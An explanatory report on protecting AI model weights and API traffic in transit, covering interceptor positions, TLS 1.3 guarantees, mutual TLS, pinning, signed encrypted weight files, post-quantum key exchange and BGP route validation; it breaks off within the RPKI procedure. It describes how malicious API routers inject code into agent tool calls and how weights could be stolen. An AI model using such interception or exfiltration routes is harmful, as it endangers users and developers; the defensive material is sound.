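# Securing model-weight transfers and API traffic between AI developers and deployment sites

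## What passes between an AI developer and a deployment site, and who can intercept it

In practice, a trained AI model is a set of very large files. They contain the model weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. To offer the model to users, a developer has to put the weights in at least one deployment site, a data center where the model runs. The site may belong to the developer, a cloud provider or a customer. Prompts, answers and access keys then pass between users and the site for as long as the service lasts, and much of this traffic crosses networks that neither the developer nor the user controls.

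Encryption and routing security protect data in transit. Encryption, mostly through Transport Layer Security (TLS), hides the content of a connection and lets the user's software check who is at the other end. Routing security tries to keep traffic on the path intended by the rightful holders of the internet addresses. Either can fail while the other still works, and neither protects the data beyond the point where someone decrypts it. What an interceptor can do therefore depends heavily on where they have access and what they are after.

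### The flows

Developers have to transfer weights because training and serving often happen in different places. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) distinguishes training data centers from inference data centers, which run a finished model to answer requests. New training centers tend to be built in remote places near power plants, such as in Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, while inference centers can be closer to cities and users. A developer may also use several operators at once, and each added site requires another copy of the weights and another transfer. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to have partnerships with all three of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, as of November 2025.

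After the first delivery, each site needs a new version whenever the developer retrains or corrects the model. An update may replace the whole file or only part of it. An attacker could steal an update or forge one, and a site that accepts a forged update will run somebody else's model under the developer's name.

Serving traffic is the everyday exchange of prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for serving models on protected hardware. It treats the confidentiality of user data (inputs and outputs) and of the model (weights and architecture) as separate goals, and a system can meet either one without the other.

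Credentials authorize both weight transfers and API traffic. A customer's API key, a long random string sent with each request, identifies the account to bill. A deployment site may hold a similar token that lets it fetch weights from wherever the developer stores them. Often anyone who has such a string can use it, so someone who copies the site's token may be able to request the weights directly instead of intercepting a transfer.

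The flows differ most in what happens after a loss. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. RAND (2024), the American research organization, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, adds that a thief can remove the developer's safety training and that the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

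With serving traffic, the damage instead grows for as long as the interception lasts. Intercepted prompts can't be taken back either, but the loss is limited to the exchanges that passed during that time. An interceptor who stays in place for a month gets a month of prompts from every user whose traffic passes through that point. Stolen credentials are the easiest loss to contain because the owner can cancel a key within minutes, though only after noticing that someone else has it.

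An interceptor can also do harm by altering traffic, not just by reading it. Many models now work as agents, so their answers contain tool calls, which are structured instructions that software on the customer's machine carries out. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that a single altered shell command in such an answer can run an attacker's code on a developer's computer.

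### Sizes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB), which is 8 × 10¹² bits. A link of 100 gigabits per second transfers it in 80 seconds, and a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. Both figures assume no other traffic on the link and no overhead, so real transfers take longer.

The example is about the right scale for current models. NVIDIA (2026) publishes a compressed version of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Because NVIDIA stores the bulk of them in a four-bit format, the first launch downloads only about 1.6 TB, or some 4.6 bits per parameter. The same arithmetic gives 128 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 3.6 hours at 1 gigabit. (Kimi K3's weights are public, so there is nothing to steal here; closed models of similar size face the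 same arithmetic.)

A typical text prompt is a few kilobytes. At 4 kilobytes each, 250 million prompts would fill the terabyte. Even a prompt that filled Kimi K3's context window of 1,048,576 tokens (word fragments) would be around 4 megabytes of English text, nearly 400,000 times smaller than the download. An API key is only a few dozen characters long.

An attacker who wants to intercept the weights in transit must be in position for the whole transfer and have the capacity to capture that much data. A random two-minute diversion of traffic would rarely coincide with a weight delivery, but at a busy service it would almost certainly catch prompts and keys, which are sent continuously.

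The gap also helps defenders at the site itself. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains how a cap on outbound data limits theft, since an attacker can't take more than 10 gigabytes from a data center if only 10 gigabytes leave it. Such a cap suits a serving site, which takes in a terabyte and sends out mostly text, but not the site that distributes the weights, which has to make large outbound transfers. Compression can reduce the protection that file size provides. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model sixteenfold and recovered nearly all of its test accuracy with some retraining.

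### One request, from the customer's machine to the accelerator

The table traces a request from a programmer's coding assistant to a hosted model. The answer returns along the same path, usually in small pieces as the model generates it.

| Stage | Who runs it | State of the prompt and key | What else is visible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's machine | The customer | Readable | Everything the assistant can access |
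| Name lookup | The customer's internet provider or a public lookup service | Not yet sent | The domain name of the service |
| Carriers | Internet providers and long-distance networks | Encrypted | Addresses, sizes, timing, usually the domain name |
| Intermediary, if there is one | An API router, a company gateway or a similar service | Readable | The full answer as well |
| Carriers again, after an intermediary | Internet providers and long-distance networks | Encrypted, in a new connection | Addresses, sizes, timing, usually the domain name |
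| Cloud front end | The cloud provider or the developer | Readable where TLS ends | The customer's address, or the intermediary's |
| Link from the front end to the serving machine | Usually the same operator | Encrypted only if the operator encrypts it again | Internal addresses, load |
| Serving machine and accelerator | The site's operator | Readable in memory, unless special hardware shields it | The weights |

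The assistant starts with a name lookup because it identifies the service by a domain name, while networks deliver to numerical addresses. The lookup doesn't expose the prompt, but a false answer sends the assistant to the wrong machine. Security then depends on whether the assistant detects the substitution.

Once the assistant has an address, it opens a TLS connection. After the two ends exchange keys, the carriers between them handle only ciphertext. They can still record how much data passes, when, and between which addresses.

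The connection is private only as far as the machine that holds the keys to decrypt it. This decryption, called TLS termination, often happens well before the request reaches the accelerator (the specialized chip that does the model's arithmetic). A large service normally has a front end that accepts connections from the internet, decrypts them, checks the API key and passes the request to a machine with spare capacity. The operator chooses whether to encrypt the request between the front end and that machine, and the customer has no direct way to check.

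An API router moves the TLS termination point further out, to another company. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) gives these reasons for routers' popularity: key management, lower cost, a choice of models, a fallback when one fails, and a single address that hides the differences between providers. As Xie and colleagues describe the process, the customer logs in to the router with a credential that the router's operator issued. The router ends the customer's TLS session, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's key, and opens a second TLS session to the provider. Between the two sessions, the whole exchange exists as plain text in the router's memory.

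Even when both sessions work flawlessly, a customer whose software has verified the router's identity has verified nothing behind the router. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that would expose changes made between the customer and the model. Nine of the 428 routers tested injected malicious code, which shows that the position attracts people who misuse it. The sample came from online storefronts and free community lists, so the rate of about 2 percent is probably a poor guide to the gateways that large companies buy or build.

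### Routes and certificates

The internet is made up of autonomous systems (ASes), networks that each have one operator and an identifying number. A carrier or large cloud provider runs one or more ASes. Internet addresses come in blocks called prefixes. In IPv4, the older but still common addressing scheme, an address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash in a prefix is how many of those bits are fixed. A /16 leaves 16 bits free, so it contains 2¹⁶ = 65,536 addresses; a /24 leaves 8 free and contains 256.

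Operators configure their routers to announce to neighboring ASes which prefixes they can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The neighbors pass the announcements on, each adding its own number to the path, until most of the internet has a route. BGP itself does not check whether an announcement is true. Route origin authorizations, which are signed records of which ASes may announce which prefixes, came later as a separate system.

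When two routes cover the same address, routers forward traffic along the one with the more specific prefix, meaning the smaller block. Suppose a cloud provider announces a /16 that contains its API servers. If another AS announces just the /24 around those servers, every network that accepts both routes will send traffic for those 256 addresses to that AS, however distant it is. Operators use this rule legitimately, for example to steer part of their traffic to a particular site, but it also means that a false announcement for a small block takes precedence over a true one for a larger block. A false announcement for a block of equal size competes with the true one and generally draws traffic from only part of the internet.

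Certificates should prevent someone who diverts a connection from reading its contents. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. CAs are organizations that browsers and other software trust to make these statements. A server has to present a certificate for its domain name and prove that it holds the matching private key. Someone who has only diverted the traffic can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot prove that they hold the private key.

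The certificate system has two weaknesses. First, ordinary software accepts a certificate for any domain from any certificate authority (CA) on its trusted list, not only from the CA the domain's owner chose. Second, before issuing a certificate, a CA commonly tests control of the domain by connecting to it across the internet, over routes set by the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). An interceptor who can divert that test might obtain a genuine certificate for a domain they do not own.

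### Four positions for an interceptor

A distant network can divert routes without a cable, contract or equipment near either end. Its operator, or someone who has broken into its routers, announces other people's prefixes to draw in their traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but without an acceptable certificate the interceptor can still drop, delay or measure it, or pass it on to its proper destination so that users notice little more than a slower connection. The announcement has to spread to work, so other operators can see it and filter it out, which makes the diversion easy to start but hard to sustain. Diverting a fast weight transfer would also require enough capacity to carry it, which a small network may well lack.

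A carrier or hosting provider on the path can see the same ciphertext as a BGP hijacker without announcing false routes that could expose it, because the traffic is supposed to pass through its network. It can watch for as long as its contract runs, and customers may not know which carriers they depend on. A hosting provider is closest to the server, so nearly everything addressed to that server passes through its equipment, including a certificate authority's check of who controls the domain. The company's staff, intruders in its systems, and governments with legal power over it can all use the same access.

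An intermediary that terminates TLS can decrypt the traffic because the customer has chosen it as the connection's endpoint. It can read prompts, copy keys and rewrite answers, and Xie and colleagues note that the customer's agent cannot tell a substitute from the provider's own reply. Weights can be exposed in the same way. If a download runs through a company proxy or cache that terminates TLS, whoever controls that machine can copy the weights unless the developer encrypted the file itself before sending it.

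The operator of the serving machine has the most complete access. Ordinary hardware needs the weights and prompts in readable form to compute an answer, so whoever administers the machine can reach both. In what RAND calls on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model independently, the administrator is the customer or its contractor. An outsider who breaks in gets the same access but still has to get the files out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, lists the possible routes out: the main network, the separate network that staff use to manage the equipment, and covert channels.

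One company can occupy several of these positions. A cloud provider may carry the traffic on its own network, terminate TLS at its front end and run the serving machines. Encrypting the links between these systems then gives little protection against the provider.

The defense a site needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND grades systems by the attacks they can likely stop: those by amateurs at security level 1 (SL1), by professional but opportunistic hackers at SL2, and by criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, then most standard operations by leading state-backed groups at SL4 and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024.

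The levels do not correspond exactly to the four positions. Almost anyone can set up an API router, but usually only a government can compel a carrier to cooperate. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. RAND has since become more hopeful about SL5, the top level. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design that operators could build with proven technology. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use, because it has limited connectivity and fixed software.

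## What encrypted and authenticated channels guarantee by design

With today's computers, someone who records every byte of a TLS connection can't work out the keys that encrypt it. The two ends agree on those keys in an exchange of messages called the handshake, before they send any prompt or weight file. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) specified the current version as RFC 8446 (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet protocols). RFC 9846, a minor update with the same title (Rescorla, 2026), replaced RFC 8446 in July 2026.

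The stated goal of encrypted and authenticated channels is to keep data confidential and unaltered even when an attacker, such as a route hijacker or a carrier, completely controls the network. This protection does not extend to attackers who control the machines at either end, which hold the keys.

### The TLS 1.3 handshake

The client is the machine that opens the connection, such as one running a coding assistant or fetching weights for a deployment site, and the server is the machine that accepts it.

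1. The client picks a fresh secret number a and sends the value gᵃ, along with a random number and a list of the algorithms it supports. The value g is public. The arithmetic is of a kind in which raising g to a power is easy, but recovering the power from the result is infeasible for ordinary computers.
2. The server picks its own secret b and sends gᵇ, a random number and its choice of algorithms. The client computes (gᵇ)ᵃ and the server computes (gᵃ)ᵇ. Both arrive at gᵃᵇ, a shared secret that never crossed the network. This is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which most connections now run on elliptic curves.
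3. Both ends derive temporary keys from the shared secret and encrypt the rest of the handshake. The server sends its certificate.
4. The server computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the handshake messages so far, including the certificate. It signs this hash with the private key that matches the certificate.
5. The server sends a code computed from the whole handshake and the shared secret. The client checks the certificate, the signature and the code, then answers with a code of its own.
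6. Both ends derive the keys for the actual data, one for each direction, from the shared secret and the hash of the handshake.
7. They cut the data into records of at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 bytes and encrypt each one with a method that also detects changes. The record's position in the sequence feeds into the encryption, so an interceptor can't repeat or reorder records unnoticed.

The server's signature defeats an interceptor that runs a separate key exchange with each end. The interceptor doesn't know b, so it has to send the client its own value, gᵐ. The client will then accept only a signature over a transcript that contains gᵐ. The real server signed a transcript containing gᵇ, so the interceptor can't reuse that signature, and it can't make a new one without the server's private key.

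Weight transfers are large enough to reach a limit that ordinary web traffic seldom does. For AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, Rescorla gives a limit of about 24 million full records under one set of keys. That is 2²⁴·⁵ × 2¹⁴ bytes, or roughly 389 gigabytes, so a 1-terabyte file sent over a single connection needs two key changes. The 2026 version requires these changes.

An interceptor can also cut a transfer short. TLS uses a message to mark the end of the data. If the connection closes without that message, the receiver can't verify that everything arrived, so the downloading software has to treat the file as incomplete.

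TLS 1.3 also has a faster mode with weaker protection. A client that already shares a key with the server, usually from an earlier connection, can send data in its first message. An interceptor may be able to copy and resend that message. The repeat could do real damage if the API bills each request or if its requests set off actions elsewhere. Rescorla requires TLS software to leave this mode off unless the application enables it.

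### What the proofs establish

Older versions of TLS were repeatedly attacked and repaired. For TLS 1.3, the working group invited researchers to analyze the drafts before release, who produced both symbolic and computational proofs. *LURK-T* (2025) explains the difference. In a symbolic analysis, a tool checks what an attacker could achieve by following the protocol's rules. A computational analysis treats messages as strings of bits and attackers as algorithms with limited computing time, and it bounds their chance of success. No theorem shows that symbolic results for TLS also hold in the computational setting, so researchers need both.

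*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2017), is the most detailed symbolic analysis. It models draft 21, a near-final version, with every handshake mode and unlimited simultaneous connections. The attacker in the model can intercept, delete, change and invent messages, and steal keys. One of the software-generated proofs is almost a million lines long.

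Their main result concerns secrecy. If one end believes it has agreed on keys with an authenticated peer, the attacker does not know those keys, on certain conditions:

- Nobody had stolen the peer's private signing key before the two ends agreed on the keys.
- Nobody had learned the secret numbers that either end used for key exchange before that point.
- Nobody has obtained a pre-shared key belonging to either end. (A pre-shared key is a secret that both ends already hold, often from an earlier connection.) When the handshake also includes a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange, a later theft of this key does no harm.
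- The cryptography is perfect, meaning that no one can decrypt or sign without the right key.

Under similar conditions, Cremers and colleagues proved that both ends hold the same keys, that each connection uses different keys, and that the server is the one the client thinks it is. They covered six of the eight properties that the draft claimed, omitting the concealment of the endpoints' identities and full protection against an attacker who downgrades the connection to an older version or a weaker algorithm.

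On the computational side, *It Takes a Village* (2025) credits an analysis of draft 18 with the first machine-checked cryptographic proof of TLS 1.3, and describes a verified reference implementation of the record layer. Together, these results are unusually strong evidence that a protocol's design is secure, but weaker evidence about any particular API server, which probably runs a different TLS library with its own bugs.

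Most of the risk to AI traffic lies in the proof's assumptions, such as the assumption that endpoints are honest. An API router can meet every condition of the proof in each of its two sessions and still read everything, because it is an endpoint of both.

Keeping keys uncompromised is also harder than it sounds, because a large service may store its private key on many front-end machines, and anyone who copies it from one of them can impersonate the service. *LURK-T* presents a design that lets a server use a signing key kept on a separate machine, and extends the proofs to this design.

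The analysis does not cover whether certificates are issued correctly. Cremers and colleagues assume that each party has a signing key and the matching certificate, and Rescorla leaves the detailed rules for checking certificates to other documents. If a certificate authority gives an interceptor a certificate for the developer's domain, as has happened in experiments and in real attacks, the client sets up a secret channel with the interceptor instead of the developer.

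### Mutual TLS, pinning and private CAs

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. The client then sends an API key or token through the channel, and anyone who has a copy can use it. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and, like the server, signs the handshake with its own private key. If the server requires this, authentication no longer depends on the token staying secret.

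However, the client still trusts any server with an acceptable certificate. How much this matters depends on who opens the connection. If a deployment site connects to fetch weights and an interceptor holds a false certificate for the developer's download server, the interceptor can pose as the developer to the site. It can't then pose as the site to the developer, because the site's signature covers the transcript of a different handshake, the one between the site and the interceptor. The interceptor may get the site's token, but the developer's server will refuse it without the matching certificate. The interceptor therefore won't get the weights, though it could send the site a forged file.

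Mutual TLS does not protect the weights if the developer opens the connection to upload them and an interceptor has a false certificate for the site. The interceptor's server can accept whatever client certificate the developer presents and then receive the whole file.

Cremers and colleagues found that TLS allows a server to request a client's certificate, silently reject it, and continue as if the client were anonymous. The working group chose not to change this, and Rescorla still warns in the 2026 version that a client can't tell from TLS alone whether the server accepted its certificate. An operator who relies on mutual TLS should therefore configure the server to drop clients without a valid certificate.

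With certificate pinning, the client software carries the server's expected certificate or public key and rejects any other, even one with a valid CA signature, so it no longer has to assume that every CA on its list issues certificates correctly. The main drawback is rigidity. If a thief copies the pinned server's private key, clients go on trusting it until someone updates them, and if the developer switches to a new key at once, clients with the old pin stop working. A spare key, pinned in advance and stored offline, makes key changes easier to manage.

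A private CA gives similar protection with more flexibility. The developer runs its own CA, and the software at both ends trusts only certificates from it. Security then no longer depends on public CAs behaving well, or on their checks of domain control, which cross the open internet, reaching the right server. It depends instead on the private CA's signing key. The private CA has to replace the usual list of public CAs, because adding it to that list makes the client trust more organizations than before. Companies that inspect their employees' encrypted traffic add a private CA this way so that laptops accept certificates made by the company's proxy.

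Private CAs and pinning suit transfers between a developer and its deployment sites, because one organization can often configure both ends. They are much less suitable for a public API, because customers run thousands of different programs that the developer doesn't control. Public API traffic will therefore probably continue to rely on the public certificate system for trust.

### TLS, IPsec and MACsec between data centers

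Operators can also encrypt the link between two data centers at a lower network layer, without changing the programs that use it. IPsec encrypts internet packets and, between sites, usually runs from one gateway to another. It wraps each packet inside a new one, so the only addresses outsiders can see are the gateways'. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, the units of data that neighboring network devices exchange, and commonly runs in hardware at the full speed of the link.

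| Protocol | What it encrypts | Machines that hold the keys | Where the data is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | The data of one connection | The two machines that terminate the connection | On those machines and behind them |
| IPsec between gateways | Whole packets, including internal addresses | The gateway at each site | On the gateways and the local network behind each one |
| MACsec | Frames on one link | The network devices at each end of that link | In every switch or router along the way |

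MACsec is a good defense against someone who taps a fiber between two buildings, but not against a compromised switch, because the switch decrypts each frame before forwarding it. If the operator buys encryption as part of a carrier's service, the carrier's equipment may hold the keys, in which case the carrier can read the traffic. IPsec places the keys at the edge of each site, so carriers cannot read the data, but it remains exposed to anyone inside the local network. TLS can run all the way from the machine that stores the weights to the machine that will load them.

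These protections can be layered, so that a weight transfer runs over TLS, inside an IPsec tunnel, across a MACsec link. An interceptor on the fiber then has to break all three to read the file, but the file is readable on the receiving machine.

### Protecting the file as well as the channel

TLS leaves weights readable at any proxy, cache or storage service that terminates the connection on the way. A developer can protect the weights at these points by encrypting and signing the file itself.

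Before the first delivery, the developer creates a signing key pair. The private key stays on an offline machine, and an employee installs the public key at the site. The site can then verify the developer's signature without a certificate authority.

For each delivery, the developer generates a random 256-bit file key and encrypts the weights with it. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the developer's software splits the file into chunks of, say, 2²⁴ bytes (about 16.8 megabytes), which makes 59,605 chunks. Each chunk gets a 16-byte authentication tag, adding less than a megabyte in total. The software also includes each chunk's number in the encryption so that nobody can swap chunks around.

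The developer then hashes the encrypted file and writes a short manifest with the hash, the model's name, a version number and the intended site. The developer signs the manifest. The file and the manifest go to the site over TLS.

The file key is sent separately. A courier might carry it in a hardware device, or the developer might encrypt it so that only a security module at the site can recover it. A more elaborate option is to release the key only after remote attestation has verified what software the serving machine runs.

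The site verifies the signature, checks that the version is newer than the installed one, recomputes the hash, and only then decrypts and loads the weights.

An interceptor could defeat TLS with a false certificate or by taking over the proxy where the connection ends. If TLS were the only protection, they would get the full weights. Here they get a terabyte of ciphertext, the manifest, and any token the site sent with its request. They learn which model is going where, and they might use the token to download more copies of the same ciphertext. Changing even one byte would make the hash fail to match, and they can't substitute another model because they can't sign its manifest.

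Attackers can still block the delivery, which keeps the site on its old version. They can also replay an older package with a genuine signature, perhaps for a model with a known weakness, and only the version check stops that. Or they can keep the ciphertext and try to steal the file key later, from the site's staff or from the security module.

The scheme depends on sending the file key by a separate route. If the developer sends the key through the same TLS connection as the file, anyone who defeats TLS gets both, and the extra encryption provides no protection against them. A signature alone would expose a forged model but leave the weights readable to an interceptor.

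Serving traffic can't be protected in quite the same way. A customer can encrypt a prompt so that only the serving machine, and not the front end, can read it, but the serving machine must still decrypt it.

### Forward secrecy and recorded traffic

Forward secrecy means that the later theft of a long-term key doesn't expose earlier connections. TLS 1.3 provides it because the server's private key only signs the handshake. The encryption keys come from temporary secrets that both ends generate for each connection and then delete. Someone who records a weight transfer in March and steals the server's private key in June can impersonate the server from then on, but can't decrypt the recording.

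Forward secrecy requires both ends to erase the temporary secrets. A connection that relies on a pre-shared key alone, without a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange, doesn't have it.

Forward secrecy also protects only earlier traffic. An attacker who steals the current traffic keys from a running machine can compute all later keys on that connection, even after scheduled key changes. Only a new handshake with a fresh key exchange restores secrecy, which is a reason not to keep one connection between two data centers open for months.

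A large quantum computer would defeat forward secrecy. A recording of the connection contains gᵃ and gᵇ, because both crossed the network in the clear. Shor's algorithm, which runs on quantum computers, recovers a from gᵃ, even if the endpoint has deleted a. The attacker can then compute gᵃᵇ and every key derived from it. An interceptor can therefore store the recording now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Even a frontier model's weights would be easy to store, because at about a terabyte they fit on one ordinary hard drive.

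AES encryption with 256-bit keys should remain secure against quantum computers, since the best known quantum attacks on it are still impractical. In the worked transfer, decrypting the recorded TLS session with a quantum computer would therefore reveal only the encrypted file. An interceptor can't record a key carried by courier, but if the developer had sent the file key under ordinary elliptic-curve or RSA encryption, an interceptor who recorded that message could decrypt it with a quantum computer too.

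### Hybrid post-quantum key exchange

The standard remedy is hybrid key exchange, which runs an elliptic-curve exchange alongside a newer method and derives the keys from both results, so an attacker has to break both. It is meant to protect against quantum computers without relying entirely on mathematics that researchers have studied for less time. The transition to post-quantum cryptography is the stated motive for the TLS working group's draft on hybrid key exchange, listed in Potaroo's *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts*.

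The newer method is usually ML-KEM, a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM). The client sends a fresh public key, and the server uses it to wrap a random secret that only the client can unwrap. *A Throughput-Oriented Analytical Model for Post-Quantum Security Protocols* (2026) divides the client's work in such a handshake into generating a KEM key, unwrapping the secret and verifying a signature. In the most common hybrid, the two sides' key shares total about 2.3 kilobytes, which is noticeable for a short prompt but negligible for a weight transfer.

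Hybrid key exchange is already common on the web. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that hybrid key exchange protected most of the human traffic reaching its network. Automatic browser updates explain much of this adoption. API traffic may well lag behind, because it comes from programs whose TLS libraries somebody has to update. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used of these libraries, added ML-KEM only in version 3.5, released in April 2025.

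Anyone can test whether an AI API supports hybrid key exchange, since the server's choice appears in its first reply, before encryption starts. A positive result applies only to the connection up to where TLS terminates. A router might offer hybrid key exchange to its customers but use an older exchange for its own connection to the provider.

Because a developer and a deployment site know each other in advance, they can also use a pre-shared key. RFC 9973, a July 2026 standard (abstract reproduced in canory, 2026), lets them combine this key with certificates and ordinary key agreement. If they exchange the key by hand, an attacker with a quantum computer can't decrypt the connection from a recording alone. Rescorla cautions that an earlier version of this extension had received less analysis than TLS 1.3 itself.

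Nobody knows when a suitable quantum computer will exist, but estimates of the required size have dropped sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. No publicly known machine is close to that scale. TLS 1.3 no longer uses RSA for key exchange, but the elliptic curves it usually uses instead are, if anything, easier for a quantum computer to break.

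Replacing signatures with quantum-resistant ones is less urgent than replacing key exchange, because a quantum computer built in 2035 can't impersonate a server in a 2026 handshake. The exception is a signing key whose public half stays in use for a long time, such as the one installed at a site to verify weight files. If the site still trusts that public key when quantum computers can break it, an attacker could derive the private key and sign forged weights.

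### How long weights and conversations need to stay secret

In a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years until quantum-resistant cryptography is in place, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the current cryptography. If x + y > z, some of the traffic sent before the switch will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

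For illustration, take y = 2 and z = 10. If weights lose most of their value within 3 years, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5, which is under 10. A conversation about a medical condition or a criminal case might need to stay private for 40 years, so the sum is 40 + 2 = 42, which is over 10. Conversations can therefore need longer protection than the weights, although the weights are the more valuable target today.

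The 3-year figure is a guess. Newer models quickly overtake old ones, which limits what a thief gains from a model ten years out of date. But weights can also reveal training methods or memorized personal data, and a developer may want to keep a model with dangerous abilities out of circulation for as long as possible.

A weight transfer over one connection would take an attacker far less work to decrypt than a year of API traffic, because each connection with a fresh key exchange requires its own quantum computation. If one computation took a day, a single machine could decrypt 365 connections a year, a tiny fraction of an API's traffic. The attacker would have to choose which conversations to decrypt, by customer or by date, so the most exposed people are probably those a government is already interested in.

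In both cases, the protection only works if it is in place before someone records the traffic. If a developer switches to hybrid key exchange next year, the change won't protect traffic that someone recorded this year.

### What a TLS channel guarantees

The table assumes TLS 1.3 with sound software, uncompromised keys and correctly issued certificates.

| Property | Guaranteed? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
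| Confidentiality | Yes, between the two points of TLS termination | Recordings without post-quantum protection may become readable later |
| Integrity | Yes, for data in transit | The receiver must notice a transfer that ends early, and data sent in the client's first message may arrive twice |
| Peer identity | The server's always, the client's only with mutual TLS or a pre-shared key | TLS identifies the holder of a key, which may be an intermediary |
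| Availability | No | Anyone on the path can delay or drop the connection |
| Hidden metadata | Only in part | Addresses, timing and sizes stay visible; padding can blur sizes, but applications have to add it |
| Endpoint conduct | No | Either end can store, copy, alter or pass on whatever it decrypts |

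## What routing protections guarantee by design

TLS protects the contents of a connection regardless of which networks carry it, but it doesn't choose those networks. Routers choose them based on announcements from neighboring routers. The oldest protections for this process verify which router sent a message, and later ones check the routing information in it.

### Authenticating the neighboring router

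Two neighboring routers exchange BGP messages over a long-lived connection that uses TCP, a protocol that splits data into numbered segments and puts them back in order. An outsider who can send packets with a forged source address might insert a false announcement into that connection. They might also forge a TCP reset, a segment that makes the receiver close the connection. When a session closes, each router normally discards the routes it learned from the other, and traffic that relied on those routes takes another route or stops.

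The oldest defense is a shared password. *Protection of BGP Sessions via the TCP MD5 Signature Option* (Heffernan, 1998) describes how the sending router uses the MD5 algorithm to compute a 16-byte digest of each segment and the password together, then attaches the digest to the segment. The receiving router repeats the calculation and silently drops the segment if the digests differ. Because the password never crosses the network, an outsider who guesses the right sequence numbers still can't forge a reset. The document already warned of weaknesses against "concerted attacks", and researchers have since found better attacks on MD5.

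*The TCP Authentication Option* (Touch, Mankin and Bonica, 2010) specifies TCP-AO, which officially made the TCP MD5 option obsolete. TCP-AO allows stronger algorithms and derives fresh keys for each connection from a master key, so a segment recorded in one session will fail authentication in the next. It also blocks replays within a session, even one that lasts for months, and lets operators change keys without interrupting the session. Operators must install the master keys by some means outside TCP-AO. DENOG's *TCP Authentication Option*, an undated guide from the German network operators' group, describes MD5 as still widely used and TCP-AO as not widely implemented.

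TLS alone would not be enough here. Touch and colleagues point out that it protects only the data inside the TCP connection, so a forged reset can still cut the connection. A forged reset can also interrupt a weight transfer sent over TLS.

Checking digests takes processing time, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding a router with worthless segments. *The Generalized TTL Security Mechanism (GTSM)* (Gill, Heasley and colleagues, 2007) describes a hop-limit check that serves as a first filter and needs little processing. Every internet packet carries a counter with a maximum of 255, and each router that forwards the packet lowers it by one. Neighboring routers send their BGP packets with the counter at 255 and can discard any that arrive with less. A packet that has passed through six routers arrives with 249 at most, so a distant attacker can't imitate a neighbor. The check doesn't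 stop an attacker on the same link or one who has broken into the neighboring router, and some kinds of tunnel can deliver a distant packet with its counter intact. Gill and colleagues stress that the check does not replace authentication.

None of these methods checks whether an announcement is true. Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, notes that legitimate BGP routers can themselves inject false routes, either under their own identity or by posing as another router. A neighbor may also unknowingly pass on a false route it received from another router. A false route can therefore spread across the whole internet even when every session is correctly authenticated.

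### Route origin authorizations and validation

A network needs an independent record of who may announce which addresses before it can test an announcement, and the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides one. Its certificates record which organizations hold which address blocks, following the hierarchy of registries that allocate them. A holder can sign a route origin authorization (ROA), which lists an AS and the prefixes it may originate. The ROA can also set a maximum length, which is the longest prefix (and so the smallest block) that the AS may announce within the range.

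Unlike TLS certificates, these certificates cover IP addresses and AS numbers instead of domain names, so an API customer's software can't use them to identify a server. Only the holder of the addresses can sign a ROA for them, so a developer whose API runs on a cloud provider's addresses depends on that provider to sign one. ROAs are public, so the developer can check whether the provider has done so.

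A network that wants to use the records downloads the collection to a local server, verifies the signatures there, and passes its routers a plain list of prefixes, maximum lengths and AS numbers. The routers then perform route origin validation (ROV). Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define the procedure, published as RFC 6811, roughly as follows:

1. Read the origin of the route, which is the last AS number in its path, since each later AS adds its own at the front.
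2. Find every entry on the list whose prefix is the same as the announced prefix or contains it. If there are none, the result is *not found*.
3. Among those entries, look for one that names the same origin AS and has a maximum length at least as long as the announced prefix. If there is one, the result is *valid*, even if other entries disagree.
4. If no entry passes both tests, the result is *invalid*.

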